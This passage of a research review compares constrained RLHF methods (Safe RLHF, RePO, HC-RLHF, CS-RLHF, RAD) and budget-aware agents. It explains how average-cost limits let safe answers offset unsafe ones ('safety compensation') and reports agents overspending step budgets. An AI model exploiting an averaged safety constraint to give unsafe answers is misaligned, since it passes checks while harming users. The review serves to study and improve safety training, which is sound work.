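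| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as the other method.

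The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. The cost model that scored the test answers was also used in training, which tends to make both methods look better. GPT-4o judged far fewer answers safe, partly because it was given different prompts, many of them malicious, but it ranked the methods in the same order. The methods also differed in more than their treatment of negative scores. On Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was one Dai and colleagues had released earlier, and on Llama3.2-3B, RePO used a learning rate two and a half times higher.

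In a further experiment that isolates the effect better, Peng and colleagues selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had a negative average cost, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. They trained the model five times with Safe RLHF and five times with RePO. By the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. Safety compensation predicts this result, because an ordinary multiplier corrects only the average cost, which was already below the limit.

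RePO removes the negative credit but still averages scores across prompts. A score of 50 on one prompt in a hundred adds as much to the penalty as 0.5 on every prompt. Only an average positive cost of exactly zero would imply that every answer is safe, and neither model reached it. Because λ has a maximum, the reward for a sufficiently helpful answer can also outweigh the penalty for it being unsafe.

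### Requiring every answer to be safe

The strict rule that Dai and colleagues started from may be impossible to satisfy. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so it can't exclude a harmful answer unless a filter blocks it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) relaxes the rule for a similar reason, since the cost of every possible answer would have to stay below zero. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that meets this requirement "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

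The theory behind multipliers also doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some policy's cost is strictly below the limit. The limit is zero, and the average of max(C, 0) can never be negative. RePO therefore replaces the true multiplier with a penalty that only grows.

A strict rule would also enforce every mistake the cost model makes. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. If a cost model wrongly gives a positive score to every useful answer to a prompt, the chatbot can only refuse. If it also gives refusals a positive score, no answer is allowed.

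Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, explain how such mistakes arise. With k answers to a prompt, the cost model learns from k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. Even when two answers are both harmless, the model has to score one as more harmful, and with enough comparisons this can push a safe answer's score above zero. They construct an example with five answers. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model was sensitive to alarming words, and that it marked a reply advising a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe.

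In their tests, that cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot, although a human expert judged at least 714 of them safe. Peng and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 90.6%. The two teams used different prompts, but a gap this wide suggests that they also applied the cost model differently.

Some methods enforce safety while the chatbot is writing. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adapts Sootla and colleagues' idea of adding the remaining budget to the state, and aims for safety with probability 1. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only harm that the cost function detects. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost during generation, but its underlying constraint is still on average cost.

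### Safety margins and fixed penalties

A chatbot may appear to meet an average limit only because the test happened to include easy prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it adds a margin to the measured average, in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores. It then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training and releases it only if

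average + t·s/√m ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m the number of test prompts and τ the limit. For 90% confidence and a large test, t is about 1.28. If the model fails, the program reports that it found no solution.

This gives confidence only about the average. Suppose a chatbot scores −10 on half of 4,000 test prompts and +5 on the other half. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation s is 7.5, so the left-hand side is −2.35. With a limit of zero, the chatbot passes even though half its answers are unsafe.

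In 30 runs at 90% confidence, no model exceeded the limit, which is just enough evidence to rule out a 10% failure rate. In single runs at five limits between 0 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as the test contains, which people trying to provoke harmful answers will not do. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without safety labels, so a score of zero doesn't reliably mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

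Pandit and colleagues' method, CS-RLHF, replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight on the overrun:

maximise J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d)

where J_R is the average reward, J_C the average cost and d the budget. For rewards between 0 and R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's overrun within ε, because a larger overrun would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward.

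A fixed weight works here, although it failed on the five shortcuts, because the penalty applies only to cost above the budget. With a budget of 8 and a weight of 3, each unit of cost up to 8 adds at least 2 units of reward with no penalty, while each unit beyond 8 adds 2 units of reward but incurs a penalty of 3. The best policy therefore has a total cost of exactly 8.

RePO sets negative scores to zero before averaging, while CS-RLHF averages first and then takes the maximum of the result and zero. In the two-prompt example, RePO's formula gives 2.5 and CS-RLHF's gives 0. In practice, CS-RLHF's cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, but low scores can still offset high ones. With a limit of 0.5, scores of 0.05 and 0.85 would incur no penalty because their average is 0.45. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that a rule for each answer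 would make training brittle because it would depend on the worst possible answer.

Human judges preferred CS-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's, with a win rate of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness over 1,172 prompts. The two methods differ in both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed weight contributed.

### Constraining the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. Their method, RAD, sorts the scores of the new chatbot and of the original model and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's score is lower at every rank. To train towards this, RAD adds up the improvements and requires a total of at least κ:

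∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the score that a share q of answers fall at or below, and the weights w(q) set how much each rank counts. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and weights on the top ranks alone correspond to CVaR, the average of the worst scores.

The formula leaves out ranks where the new model is worse. With equal weights, if a chatbot improved by 20 points on the safer half of the distribution and got 5 points worse on the other half, it would still meet the κ of 10 that the team used. This is another form of safety compensation. The paper's guarantee therefore holds in full only if the new model is no worse at any rank that counts. The team expects this to be nearly true by the end of training.

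They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, three times with each set of weights. According to the cost model, 55% of answers were safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% with equal weights and 97% with the CVaR weights. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, but its tail was better, so it gave fewer unsafe answers. This advantage mostly disappeared on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%.

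### Agents that read their budget

Language models can also act as agents that complete tasks over many steps, and researchers have recently trained them to keep to a budget stated in the prompt. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) limit the number of steps, tokens or API calls (requests to other software) an agent may use, rather than the harm it may cause. They trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated apps by writing code, and on a text-based grid world.

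The agent reads its total and remaining budget at every turn, but before training, the larger model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%.

A limit on average steps would be a poor training target, because the agent could exceed small budgets and make up for it by staying well under large ones. Suppose half the requests allow 10 steps and half allow 32, and the agent uses 15 and 20. Its average of 17.5 is within the average budget of 21, but it exceeds the budget on every 10-step request. Checking the average separately for each budget doesn't solve the problem. With a budget of 10, an agent that takes 6 steps on 60% of requests and 15 on the rest averages 9.6 but exceeds the budget 40% of the time.

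Lamb and colleagues therefore limit how often the agent overspends, separately for each budget b:

P(spending > b) ≤ δ

One task can still offset another. If δ is 10%, the agent may overspend on every one of the hardest tenth of its tasks.

They compared eleven training objectives. One, Dual, uses this constraint, with a learned penalty for overspending at each budget and a further penalty for the size of the overrun. Two simpler objectives, Gate and Gate-Neg, use fixed rewards.

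| Objective | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |

Gate-Neg generally produced the agents that kept to the budget most often. It is the only one of the three methods under which an agent that can't finish in time always does better to stop than to overspend. However, its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. Cutting off every training episode at the budget did even worse, at 7.6 points below, perhaps because the agent never saw what happens after it overspends.

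The trained agents changed both how they worked and when they stopped. With 10 steps, they made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. None complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still requires a cut-off. Most of their comparisons use a single training run per method.

These results don't show that an agent could keep to a budget for harm. A program can count steps exactly and report how many remain after each turn, but harm has to be estimated, often only after the action is complete. If the estimate is too low, the agent will overestimate its remaining budget.

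### Which prompts get the unsafe answers

An optimal chatbot under a limit on average harm would give its unsafe answers where they add the most helpfulness per unit of harm. Published results don't settle whether trained chatbots do this, and some suggest they don't.

Chittepu and colleagues divided Safe RLHF's answers by whether the reward model scored them above or below the original model's answers to the same prompts. Of the higher-scoring answers, 96% were safe, compared with 61% of the lower-scoring ones. Since 93% were safe overall, the lower-scoring answers must be about a tenth of the total, but they include roughly half of the unsafe ones. This suggests that many unsafe answers were not especially helpful. The evidence is limited, though, because the relevant comparison is with the best safe answer to the same prompt, and the original model's answer may itself have been unsafe.

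Peng and colleagues' results on Alpaca-7B raise a similar doubt. The model trained with RePO was more helpful than the one trained with Safe RLHF and had a lower average cost. Since an optimal policy under the average limit is at least as helpful as any other policy that meets it, the Safe RLHF model was probably well short of the optimum. Some of its unsafe answers may be training failures that did not make it more helpful.

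A developer could test this by writing or generating a safe alternative to each unsafe answer, then scoring both for helpfulness and harm. If the chatbot accepts harm in exchange for helpfulness, the extra helpfulness per unit of extra harm should be higher on prompts it answers unsafely than on prompts it answers safely.

It is also unknown how far the percentages apply to current models. The studies of harm described above trained chatbots with at most 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B dates from 2023. Negative scores can offset positive ones in the average at any model size, but the share of unsafe answers depends on the chatbot, the prompts and the cost model. A more capable chatbot may recognise harmful requests more reliably, but each unsafe answer it gives could do more damage. Developers who use an average limit with signed scores can measure the effect on their own model by calculating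 the share of answers with positive cost, and can report it next to the average.
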